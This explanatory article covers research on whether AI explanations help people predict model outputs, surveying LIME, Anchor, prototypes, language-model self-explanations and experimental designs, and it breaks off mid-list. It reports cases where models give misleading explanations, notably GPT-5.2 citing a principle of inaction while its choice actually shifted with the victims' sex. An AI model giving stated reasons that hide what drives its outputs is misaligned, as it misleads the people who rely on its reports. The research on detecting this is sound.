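# Measuring whether AI explanations help people predict a system's outputs

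## What it means for an explanation to help someone predict an AI system

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to give people usable explanations of why an AI system produces its outputs. Researchers have built many methods for generating these explanations, but they disagree on how to tell a good one from a poor one. One practical proposal is to test whether people predict the system's outputs better with an explanation than without it.

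The target model is the system whose outputs a predictor tries to forecast. The predictor is usually a person but can be a second AI program. Simulatability is how accurately a predictor can forecast the target model's outputs.

### Target models and their explanations

Most experiments use target models that choose between a few possible answers, because a forecast is then either right or wrong. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used one neural network that classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another that used personal records to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. More recent work often uses a language model as the target. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) had language models answer yes/no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

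One of several forms of explanation is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input (a word, a patch of an image, a column in a table) by how much it contributed to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a well-known method of this kind called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME uses only the target model's inputs and outputs, not its internal workings. It takes one input, makes many altered copies by removing parts at random, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and displays a handful of parts with their weights in the sum. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as contributing to that prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

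Another example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows why such a list might help people predict outputs. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of messages it had not seen in training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. They used the example to argue that nobody should trust this classifier. But a reader of the explanation could also predict that a devout message with "Posting" in its header has a fair chance of being classified as atheist, which few people would predict unaided.

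Rules are a second form of explanation. The Anchor method searches for a short list of conditions under which the target model will, with high probability, give the same output as it gave for the original input. For a film review, the condition might be the presence of one or two particular words. With a rule, the reader can see when the output should stay the same without adding up weights, as a feature attribution requires, but the rule gives no information about inputs that its conditions do not cover.

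The prototype method explains an output by example. In Hase and Bansal's version, a neural network compares each new input with a stored set of typical cases, 40 for each class of film review and 20 for each class of income record, and assigns the input to the class of the case it most resembles. The reader sees that case and scores for the features that mattered to the match. The network reaches its output through this comparison, whereas LIME and Anchor approximate a model that already exists.

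A language model can also write out reasons for its own answer, without a separate explanation method. Researchers call these self-explanations. Hong and Roth collected two types. In chain-of-thought explanations, the model writes out its reasoning step by step on the way to an answer. In post-hoc explanations, it justifies an answer it has already given. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A language model assesses two patients for heart disease whose profiles differ only in age, and it gives different answers. Age therefore made the difference, and a good explanation of the first answer should have mentioned it. A reader who knew that age mattered would have had some chance of predicting the second answer.

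### Prediction as the criterion

The idea of judging explanations by prediction goes back at least to *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016), which calls a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, 2022) lists that paper first among simulatability experiments.

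The experiment behind the definition was small, and it tested how well people could classify images, not how well they could forecast an AI system's outputs. Kim and colleagues had developed a way to summarise a large dataset using prototypes, which are typical examples, and "criticisms", which are examples the prototypes fail to represent. Participants saw six groups of animal images, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to say which group a new image belonged to. Jitkrittum (2017) gives the results in journal-club slides that share the paper's title. Participants assigned 87.5% of images correctly when they saw prototypes with criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen images and 56% with the full collection. These results are weak evidence, because the paper's text gives only four participants (Kim's own slides give three) and the spread within each condition was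 wide. Later researchers kept the definition but mostly dropped "efficiently" from it, and their measure of gain counts correct forecasts but not the time people took to make them.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that the field judged interpretability on a "you'll know it when you see it" basis. The experiments they proposed as a remedy included two simulation tasks that put the definition into practice. In forward simulation, a person is given an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, a person is given an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change for the model to produce a different output.

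Hase and Bansal changed the second task, counterfactual simulation. They found it impractical to collect and mark people's own suggested edits on a large scale, so they made the edits themselves and asked people to forecast the output for the edited input. Counterfactual simulation now usually means this version, in which the predictor knows the output for the original input and forecasts the output for an altered one. Forward simulation means forecasting the output for a new input.

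*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, a 2021 paper on explanations of image classifiers, starts from the linear classifier, a model that adds up weighted features. People consider this kind of model easy to interpret because they can remember its rule and work out its output for any input. If an explanation gives people a similar grasp of a more complicated model, they should also get better at predicting its outputs. Whether accurate predictions are enough to count as understanding is a separate question.

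*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) objects that the 2016 definition does not say whether the user may have tools. If tools are allowed, the user can run an identical copy of the neural network, and every network becomes perfectly interpretable. If they are not, most of modern science fails the test, because scientists cannot get far without instruments. The paper accepts that the problem does not arise for image recognition, where the definition originated and where human eyesight is the assumed tool. Elsewhere the objection holds against the definition as worded, but it is weaker against a test that compares people's predictions with and without the explanation. If people have the same tools in both conditions, the tools cannot account for the difference between their scores. With a copy of the network, they could predict every output without the explanation,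 so the explanation could not improve their scores.

### Baseline accuracy, gain and headroom

Suppose a person tries to forecast 20 outputs of a target model without any explanation and gets 12 right. Her baseline accuracy, the share she predicts correctly without the explanation, is 60%. She then studies the explanations, forecasts another 20 outputs of similar difficulty, and gets 14 right, or 70%. The gain is the difference between the two:

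gain = accuracy with the explanation − baseline accuracy = 70% − 60% = 10 percentage points

Suppose someone else gets 19 of the 20 right at the start. His baseline accuracy is 95%, so he can gain at most 5 points, however good the explanation is. The distance between baseline accuracy and the highest attainable accuracy is called the headroom. The first person had 40 points of it and the second had 5. A ceiling effect occurs when a high baseline leaves so little headroom that any gain must be small. Hong and Roth note, when defining their own measure, that a gain near zero suggests the explanation had limited impact, and that one reason may be that accuracy was already high without it. Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the headroom to get a normalised gain.

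The highest attainable accuracy is sometimes below 100%. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can give different outputs to the same input on different runs. If a model answers "yes" to a question on nine runs out of ten, the best forecast for a single run is "yes", which will be wrong a tenth of the time. On questions like this, an explanation can raise a person's accuracy from a baseline of 85% by at most about 5 percentage points.

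A small gain can also come from a floor effect, where the task is so hard that people cannot do it even with a useful explanation. Someone who scores 10 out of 20 on yes/no outputs both before and after seeing the explanation is doing no better than chance. Her scores cannot show whether the explanation was useless or contained the right information in a form she could not apply to these questions in the time she had.

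An explanation can also make predictions less accurate. Mayne and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, and its written reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model swerved. A predictor who relied on the stated principle would have wrongly expected the model to stay on course again, and might have done better without the explanation.

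### Why accuracy with the explanation is not enough

Counting how many outputs people forecast correctly after reading an explanation doesn't by itself show that the explanation helped, because people can forecast many outputs without one. Most readers of a glowing film review will expect a competent model to label it positive, whatever the explanation contains. In Hase and Bansal's experiments, which used tasks with two possible outputs, people correctly forecast 62.67% of outputs on film reviews and 70.74% on income records before seeing any explanation. Hase and Bansal reported that no earlier evaluation had compared people's forecasts on the same examples with and without explanations.

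Comparing participants' scores with guessing can overstate how much an explanation helps. In a study by Xie and colleagues, 50 participants predicted whether a question-answering system had answered correctly, rather than what its answer would be. The system was right on exactly half of the 100 questions, so guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 58.17% when they saw only the question and the system's answer, and 63.50% when they also saw an explanation made up of simpler sub-questions and the system's answers to them. The explanation therefore added about 5.3 points, whereas a comparison with guessing would give 13.5.

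In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), annotators read a language model's explanation of one answer and judged what answer it implied for a changed question. The score was the share of those inferences that matched the model's real output. In one example, a model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human being. An annotator could probably predict the same model's answer about a dog from general knowledge alone, but a correct prediction would still raise the score. The measure is useful for checking whether a model's answers are consistent with its explanations, but it cannot show how much the explanations helped annotators predict those answers.

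*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the comparison in symbols. Let x be the original input, y the target model's output, e the explanation, and x′ the altered input. The predictor P forecasts the output for x′ twice:

without the explanation: P(x, y, x′)

with the explanation: P(x, y, e, x′)

The only difference between the two lines is e, so a difference in accuracy between them reflects the explanation.

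The baseline does not remove every false success. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, identify two ways to predict an output correctly without learning anything from the explanation's content. The reader can guess from the input alone, which the baseline accounts for, or the explanation can give away the output being predicted, which is called leakage. For example, an explanation that ends "so the review is positive" will raise accuracy on that review to nearly 100%, even if the reader understands nothing about the model.

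### Faithfulness, trust and better decisions

Predictive gain is easy to confuse with other qualities people want from explanations, especially faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the target model's output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats faithfulness as a property of the explanation and understanding as a state of the person. A faithful explanation doesn't always produce understanding. For example, a full listing of a network's internal weights is perfectly faithful but would help almost nobody. Researchers differ on how closely to connect faithfulness and predictive gain. Mayne and colleagues use predictive gain as a measure of faithfulness, while Hong and Roth ask whether self-explanations can help people even if they are not strictly faithful.

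Satisfaction and trust ratings measure how people feel about an explanation or a system, and they can be high even when people predict the system's outputs poorly. Hase and Bansal found no sign that users' ratings of explanations predicted how much they helped with counterfactual simulation. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of visual explanations, participants' average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 after they saw how they had scored.

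Helping people predict an AI system's outputs is different from helping them make better decisions with it, such as more accurate medical diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim have a separate category for experiments that test such decisions, in which real users do the real task. A doctor might be able to predict every output of a diagnostic model and still not know which ones to overrule.

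## Setting up the prediction test

Hase and Bansal designed one procedure for measuring gains in forward simulation and another for counterfactual simulation, and researchers still use versions of both.

### The forward test

Participants in Hase and Bansal's forward test went through four stages:

1. They studied 16 examples. Each showed an input (a film review excerpt or a person's record), its correct label and the target model's output, with no explanation.
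2. They forecast the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had. They could not look back at the examples.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, which now came with explanations.
4. They forecast the outputs for the same new inputs again, still without looking back.

The first round of forecasts gives the baseline accuracy, and the difference between the two rounds gives the gain.

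Participants had to apply what they learned from 16 explained cases to predict the model's outputs for other cases, whose explanations they never saw. For example, if the explanations of several income records all gave a large weight to being married, a participant might conclude that the model tends to place married people above $50,000 a year, and use that rule on a new record. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed showing participants an explanation of each input whose output they had to predict, but a LIME explanation displays the model's predicted output, so it would have revealed the answer.

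### The counterfactual test

In the counterfactual test, participants saw 32 inputs (or 16 if time was short), each with its correct label, the target model's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the altered version. In the second round, they saw the same material with an explanation of the model's output for the original input, and predicted again. They could see everything they needed while they answered, so the test had no separate study stage.

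For each input, a program generated 10,000 altered versions and ran the target model on them. It then randomly picked one that gave the required output, which was the same as the original output half the time. In an income record, the program changed one to three entries. In a review, it replaced up to five words where possible, choosing substitutes that tend to appear in similar contexts. Such words don't always mean the same thing, and some of the resulting sentences were odd.

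### What Hase and Bansal found

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person and paid them $15 an hour. All had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations involved probabilities and other quantitative ideas. A screening test checked that participants understood the procedure and their explanation method. The researchers dropped two people who scored poorly on it and excluded the data of another who finished extremely quickly. They randomly assigned each participant to one explanation method and one dataset, and ten people took a second test with a new method and a new dataset. The 39 tests produced 2,166 responses, 1,103 from forward tests and 1,063 from counterfactual tests.

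The experiment compared five explanation methods: LIME, Anchor, Prototype, Decision Boundary and Composite. Decision Boundary searches for a small set of edits that changes the model's output. It shows the edits one at a time, each followed by a score for how strongly the model favours one answer over the other. Composite combines the other four methods in one display.

The table gives each method's gain in percentage points, with the 95% confidence interval as a plus-or-minus figure. The two dataset columns pool forward and counterfactual tests, and the two test columns pool reviews and income records, so both pairs of columns describe the same responses.

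| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
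| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two results in bold have intervals that exclude zero. LIME's gain on income records could plausibly be from about 2 to 20 points, and Prototype's gain in counterfactual tests from about 1 to 18. The other intervals include both zero and a useful benefit. For instance, Composite's interval on film reviews runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 15. Hase and Bansal warn that some of these methods may help by too little for their experiment to detect.

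The intervals are wide because few people saw each method. The 39 tests were spread over ten combinations of method and dataset, or about four per combination. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, as do different people's answers to the same question, so 200 responses from four people provide less information than 200 responses from 200 people. Hase and Bansal allowed for this by resampling both people and questions when calculating the intervals. They also considered whether some groups improved only because they happened to start unusually low. This probably doesn't explain the largest gains, since those groups started above the average baseline or, in one case, within 1.15 points of it.

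### Two clear results out of twenty comparisons

The experiment tested twenty gains, ten by dataset and another ten by type of test, using the same responses for both sets. LIME's result on income records had a p-value of .014, and Prototype's result in counterfactual tests had one of .032. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from zero if the explanations had no effect. Researchers often treat anything below .05 as statistically significant, but that threshold is meant for a single comparison. If none of the explanations had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one of the ten in a set would fall below .05 is:

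1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The same calculation gives about a 13% chance that the smallest of ten p-values would be .014 or lower, and about a 28% chance that it would be .032 or lower. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. Correcting for the ten comparisons in each set gives .14 for LIME and .32 for Prototype, and correcting for all twenty gives .28 and .64. Neither result is significant in either case. These figures are approximate because the comparisons were not fully independent. Everyone given the same dataset answered the same questions, and some people took two tests.

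The two results also don't confirm each other, because they come from overlapping sets of responses. They are better treated as possible effects to test in a larger experiment than as established ones. LIME's result is stronger, with a larger estimated gain and a smaller p-value.

Later work has sometimes overstated Hase and Bansal's result. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports it as a finding about forward simulation, with human accuracy of 81.9% for LIME, 75.8% for Anchor and 70.7% without an explanation, but those figures pool forward and counterfactual tests. The paper also describes a program trained to do the forecasting. After 16 training examples, the program scored 94.2% with LIME, 89.2% with Anchor and 82.3% without explanations, the same order as for people. But the program received the explanation of each input it was forecasting, which Hase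 and Bansal deliberately withheld in their forward test. The matching order is therefore weak evidence that LIME helps people in a forward test.

### How an explanation can inform a prediction

In one item from the counterfactual test, the original review was "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the target model had classified as positive. The model also classified the altered version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", as positive. Of six responses from people who used LIME or Prototype, three were correct before the explanations appeared and five were correct afterwards.

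LIME identified "funny" and "moment" as positive words. Their weights, added to the baseline value from which LIME starts, came to 1.04. The main negative word was "sucks", at −0.23. If the remaining words count for little, the total is:

1.04 − 0.23 = 0.81

LIME was approximating the model's probability of a positive label, so a total above 0.5 suggests a positive output. The altered review keeps both positive words but replaces "sucks" with "bothers". The explanation gives no weight for "bothers", which was not in the original, so the reader has to guess one. If the weight is about the same as that of "sucks", the total hardly changes. It would have to be about −0.54, more than twice the weight of "sucks", to bring the total down to 0.5. The reader can reasonably predict that the output will stay positive.

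Prototype led to the same prediction in a different way. It matched the original to a stored review: "*Murders by Numbers* isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget." It marked "but" and "funny" as the words that mattered most to the match. Both words remain in the altered version, which still follows a complaint with weaker praise.

In another item, the model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. After seeing explanations, people gave only 7 correct responses out of 13, and no explanation method improved on its first-round score.

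Anchor's rule for the original review applied only if the word "bittersweet" was present, and the altered review no longer contained it. LIME's explanation was misleading. It started from a baseline of 0.91 and gave five words weights smaller than 0.04 each. Three of those words had changed, but their weights gave no sign that changing them would turn the output negative. Decision Boundary showed a different set of edits that did produce a negative output, but the reader had no good way to tell whether those edits resembled the ones in the question.

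Hase and Bansal concluded that better explanations would have to distinguish the features sufficient to produce an output from those necessary for it. Anchor gives a condition under which the output will probably stay the same, but to predict a change, a reader needs to know which features the output depends on.

### Testing language models' own explanations

Researchers who tested language models' self-explanations had usually asked readers to predict the output being explained. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, Yanda Chen and colleagues objected that the explanation may already contain the answer, and that nobody wants to read a separate explanation for every output. An explanation is more useful if a person can read it once and then predict how the model will answer other questions, so they adapted counterfactual simulation to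 test for that.

In one example of the procedure, OpenAI's GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich) in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork, and that bacon is pork. A language model then wrote related questions, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. A reader of the explanation would expect another yes, but GPT-4 answered no. The explanation was coherent and factually sound, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer.

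Some related questions fall outside the explanation altogether. The one about pork, for example, does not settle whether GPT-4 would say that it is easy to find a café in Casablanca. Chen and colleagues call such questions unsimulatable and remove them. They then score the explanation on those that remain:

precision = questions where the reader's inference matches the model's answer ÷ all simulatable questions

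generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of simulatable questions

If an explanation lets readers infer answers to eight questions, and six of those answers match the model's, its precision is 75%. Generality measures how varied the eight questions are. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to a wider range of questions.

One of their measures of similarity is the share of words that two questions have in common. Without small words such as "is" and "to", the questions "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it difficult to find a pepperoni pizza in Casablanca?" contain eight different words and share two of them, "find" and "Casablanca", so their similarity is 2/8, or 0.25. If these were the only two simulatable questions, generality would be 0.75.

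Readers don't always agree on what an explanation implies. GPT-4 might explain its answer that a monkey would not outlive a human by giving the average lifespan of each. Some annotators thought this also implied an answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks, because it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others disagreed, because the explanation gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to judge whether the explanation logically implied an answer. Annotators could fill gaps with common knowledge, so "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, since pigs are omnivores. But they had to accept what the explanation stated, even if it was false. Three annotators judged each question, and they agreed only moderately on general-knowledge questions.

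On yes/no general-knowledge questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81.1% when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it justified its answer afterwards. The older GPT-3.5 scored about 77% with both types, and random guessing would score around 50%. To find out whether higher scores were possible, the researchers had people answer questions and explain their answers, and measured how well those explanations predicted the same people's answers to related questions. The human explanations had a precision of 91.5%, against 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same examples. When the researchers made a model argue for an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, which shows that the measure can detect a badly misleading explanation.

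Chen and colleagues' precision scores are not comparable with the accuracy figures Hase and Bansal reported in 2020. Hase and Bansal required participants to predict every output, so an explanation could not score well just by covering a few easy cases. Chen and colleagues left out questions where the explanation did not indicate what the system would answer, which excluded about 41% of the general-knowledge questions they generated. They also had no condition without explanations.

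Hong and Roth later used questions like Chen and colleagues' in two rounds like Hase and Bansal's. Their 28 volunteers correctly predicted 61.4% of GPT-4's answers without its explanations and 63.4% with them. Explanations with a precision above 80% may therefore improve people's predictions by only about two percentage points, although the two studies used different questions and Hong and Roth's sample was small.

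### When the output is a piece of writing

If the target model summarizes a news article instead of answering yes or no, nobody will predict its exact wording, even with an excellent explanation. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a prediction as a set of possible outputs. For example, someone might read in an explanation that a summary should include the key event. Given an article about the opening of the 2024 Paris Olympics, they can rule out every summary that does not mention the opening ceremony. The prediction is correct if the model's real summary is among those that remain.

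People cannot list all the summaries that remain, so Limpijankit and colleagues approximate the set with small pieces of information from the explanation, which they call atomic units. They apply the test in four steps:

1. A language model splits the explanation into units, such as "key event" and "quotes".
2. A language model writes a new article to which the explanation should apply. The article counts as simulatable only if it contains something that matches every unit.
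3. The target model summarises the new article.
4. Annotators check which units appear in that summary. Precision is the number that appear divided by the number in the explanation.

If an explanation has four units and the new summary covers three of them, precision is 75%.

The second task was medical advice, based on questions from a Taiwanese health website. This task required two types of units. Patient details, such as "frequent sneezing", had to appear in the new question, and suggested actions in the new advice.

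When student annotators judged the results, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice, depending on whether the explanation came before or after the output. Generality was about 0.5 for summaries and 0.2 to 0.26 for advice. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that language models give better explanations of their outputs on tasks that call for a skill, such as picking out the main points of a text, than on tasks that depend on stored knowledge. Small changes to a medical question can also completely change the right advice. A model's advice to someone with chest pain during exercise might be to warm up for longer, but if the question mentions a high-caffeine supplement, the advice might be to stop taking it.

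Several features of the experiment could have produced part of this difference. The instructions for news articles required abstract explanations and warned of a heavy penalty for specific ones, while the instructions for medical questions asked for particular details. This would make the news explanations more general regardless of how well the model can explain itself. Annotators also found that 96% of the news explanations were correctly split into units, but only 57% of the medical ones. However, precision rose to 1.00 when the target model could see the original explanation while writing its new outputs, which suggests that the scoring does detect whether an output follows an explanation.

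The larger problem is again the missing baseline. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that explanations "help more" on skill-based tasks. But most people would expect a news summary to mention the key event even without an explanation, so a precision of 0.8 could reflect very little help. The score also ignores anything in the output that wasn't predicted, so a summary that contained every predicted item and several surprising ones would still get a perfect score.

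Chen and colleagues proposed another way to test predictions about written outputs. A person sees the model's real output mixed with fakes and uses the explanation to pick out the real one. Each prediction is again either right or wrong, but the result depends on how well the experimenter chooses the fakes. If the explanation of a summary is that names are important, fakes that also contain names are useless, because the person can't use the explanation to tell them apart from the real summary.

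A third approach turns an open-ended output into yes/no claims about what it will contain. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five language models served as predictors. They judged such claims once from a transcript alone and once with the target model's explanation added, which restores the comparison with a baseline. Explanations from the two target models, before any special training, did not help any of the predictors.

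### Choosing between the two tests

A forward test measures whether people can extract general rules from a set of explanations and apply them to new cases, which relies heavily on memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples while making their predictions. A gain near zero may mean that the explanations contained nothing useful, or that people forgot what they had learned from them. Letting participants keep notes or look back at the explained examples would make forgetting less likely, but it would also make the test less like situations where people have to rely on memory.

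The result also depends on which examples people study. LIME and Anchor each have a procedure for choosing a small set of examples that covers as many kinds of input as possible. Hase and Bansal did not use these procedures because Prototype and Decision Boundary have no equivalent, but they acknowledge that LIME and Anchor might have done better in forward tests with them. They gave everyone the same number of examples and let people read at their own pace. Fixing the reading time instead would favour methods whose explanations are quick to understand.

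A counterfactual test measures whether an explanation shows what one particular output depended on. Participants can still see the original input, the output and the explanation, so they rely much less on memory. Hase and Bansal suggest this may be why Prototype gained 9.53 points in counterfactual tests but lost 2.64 in forward tests, because its explanations may only be useful next to the input they explain. The data are too noisy to establish this. The two results differ by about 12 points, but if the estimates were independent, the 95% interval on that difference would be about ±13 points and would include zero.

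The main weakness of a counterfactual test is that its result depends on how the experimenter alters the inputs. Hase and Bansal's program produced reviews that no critic would write, such as the one about "devoid events". They kept these because a model gives an output for any input, and they wanted to cover all its possible behaviour. But an explanation that fails on strange inputs might work well on ordinary ones. Questions written by a language model read more naturally, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such questions probably miss many of the cases an explanation covers. They recommend that users and developers decide which kinds of altered input matter to them. In Hong and Roth's experiment, the human gain ranged from −2 to +6 points depending on how they changed the questions. Mayne and colleagues pair naturally occurring inputs that differ in some respect, so they don't have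 to invent alterations.

Some researchers still use a version closer to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original, in which people make the change themselves. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), users see an input with a few attributes and must change one so the AI system gives a different output. The experimenter can mark each answer by running the system on the edited input. This is practical for a short table of attributes, but less so for a film review, which people can rewrite in many ways.

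The choice between a forward test and a counterfactual test should depend on how people will use the explanations. A forward test suits a loan officer who reads a few explained decisions during training and then has to anticipate hundreds of new ones. If the explanations are for applicants who want to know whether a higher income would have changed a refusal, a counterfactual test is the better fit.

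## Choosing what the explained condition is compared with

The size of a gain depends on the comparison as well as on the explanations. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018) found that most studies compare an explained condition with an unexplained one. But the two conditions can also differ in how much practice people get, how many examples they see and how hard they try, and any of these can affect the scores.

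### The same people before and after

Testing the same people before and after they see explanations requires fewer participants than testing separate groups, because each person provides both scores. It also prevents differences in ability between people from distorting the comparison. Hase and Bansal, who used this design, write that any improvement in the second round is "attributable only to the addition of explanations".

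This overlooks the effect of practice. By the second round of the forward test, participants had studied the 16 examples twice instead of once and had already thought about every test input. They might have improved even if the explanations were useless. They might also have become tired, which would hide a real benefit. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, by Julien Colin, Thomas Fel and colleagues, criticises the design because the unexplained round always comes first, so learning can bias the result. Reversing the order for half the participants wouldn't solve this, because people can't forget the explanations they have just seen.

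A better solution is to add a group that completes both rounds without explanations. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 70% in the group that gets explanations, and from 60% to 66% in the group that doesn't. Practice and extra study then account for about 6 of the 10 points:

gain from the explanations = (70 − 60) − (66 − 60) = 4 percentage points

Without such a group, a before-and-after gain, such as the two-point gain Hong and Roth found among their volunteers, may come partly from practice. The problem doesn't arise when the predictor is a program that starts afresh each time, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*.

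### Separate groups

Alternatively, researchers can show each person only one condition. With random assignment, the groups should be similar on average, and neither has had more practice than the other. Researchers can also test a new explanation method later and compare the results with those from the earlier groups, provided they recruit the same kinds of people.

This takes more participants. Suppose that people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points in each condition, and that r is the correlation between one person's scores with and without explanations. The 95% interval on the gain is then approximately:

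n people tested before and after: ± 1.96 × 15 × √(2(1 − r) / n)

two separate groups of n people: ± 1.96 × 15 × √(2 / n)

With 30 people and a correlation of 0.5 between their two scores, a before-and-after test gives an interval of ±5.4 points. Two separate groups of 30 give ±7.6 points, and narrowing that to ±5.4 would take 60 people in each group, or 120 in total instead of 30.

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, divided 43 people with machine learning experience among seven conditions, or about six per condition. Participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change the output of a model that detected trains and buses. The group that saw no explanations was right 56.9% of the time, with a 95% interval of ±11.5 points. The six groups that saw explanations scored between 54.2% and 68.1%, and none differed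 significantly from the group that saw none. Six people answering 12 questions each give 72 answers, and ±11.5 is about the interval expected from 72 independent answers. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. An experiment of this size could easily miss a gain of 10 points.

### Matching examples and time

The group without explanations should study the same examples and outputs as the group with them. If it sees no examples, the measured gain will include the benefit of seeing how the target model behaves as well as that of the explanations.

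Giving the explained and unexplained groups the same number of examples doesn't equalize their study time. Suppose an example takes 10 seconds to study without an explanation and 30 seconds with one. Someone who studies 16 explained examples needs eight minutes, in which another person could study 48 unexplained ones. If both then predict equally well, the explanations have reduced the number of examples needed but not the time. Researchers should match the number of examples if examples are scarce, as with a rare disease, and match the time if people's attention is the main constraint. With enough participants, they can include two unexplained groups, one matched on number of examples and the other on time.

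*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) matched the number of examples across conditions in an experiment with language models as predictors. The target model forecast a household's weekly electricity use. The predictors saw five earlier forecasts and their errors, either with or without written explanations, then judged which of four ranges the error of a new, unexplained forecast fell into. Accuracy was 40.5% after explained examples and 36.4% after unexplained ones. The interval for the effect ran from a 25% reduction in the odds of a correct answer to more than a fourfold increase, so the explanations could have hurt, made no difference or helped substantially.

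### Placebo explanations

Even if two groups study the same examples for the same time, people who see explanations may pay more attention because they have something extra to look at. Researchers can test for this with a placebo explanation, which resembles a real one but contains no useful information about the target model.

The idea of a placebo explanation comes partly from psychology. Mohseni et al. describe an experiment in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even when the reason was meaningless. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) cite a study in which people who saw placebo explanations agreed with an AI classifier more often than people who saw no explanation.

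A placebo also keeps the rest of the experience similar. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), the same researchers had people solve chess puzzles, some with explanations from an AI assistant. Whenever the assistant explained something, most of the screen blurred for a moment. This happened in the placebo group too, but not in the unexplained group, whose scores were therefore harder to compare with the others. People in the placebo group were about as satisfied with their explanations as people who received useful ones, which suggests that the placebo was convincing.

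One way to make a placebo is to swap explanations between cases. Lukassen and colleagues did this in another experiment with the same electricity forecasts. The predictors judged the size of the error correctly 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 45.8% with an explanation of a different forecast and 47.9% with the right one. These differences were not significant. A swapped explanation has the right length and style, but it may still teach the reader something general about the target model, which would make the real explanation look less useful than it is.

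A placebo can also mislead people who take it seriously. If it lowers their accuracy, a real explanation will look better against the placebo than against no explanation. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, therefore recommends that every study include a group that sees no explanations, and that studies comparing several methods add another group that sees, for example, random explanations.

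### An experiment with explained, unexplained and placebo groups

Colin and colleagues used all three kinds of group. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their checks. The target models classified images, and the explanations were heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. The placebo was a map of the parts likely to draw a person's attention, which the researchers calculated without using the target model.

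They ran three experiments with different images:

- **Huskies and wolves (242 people).** The target model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
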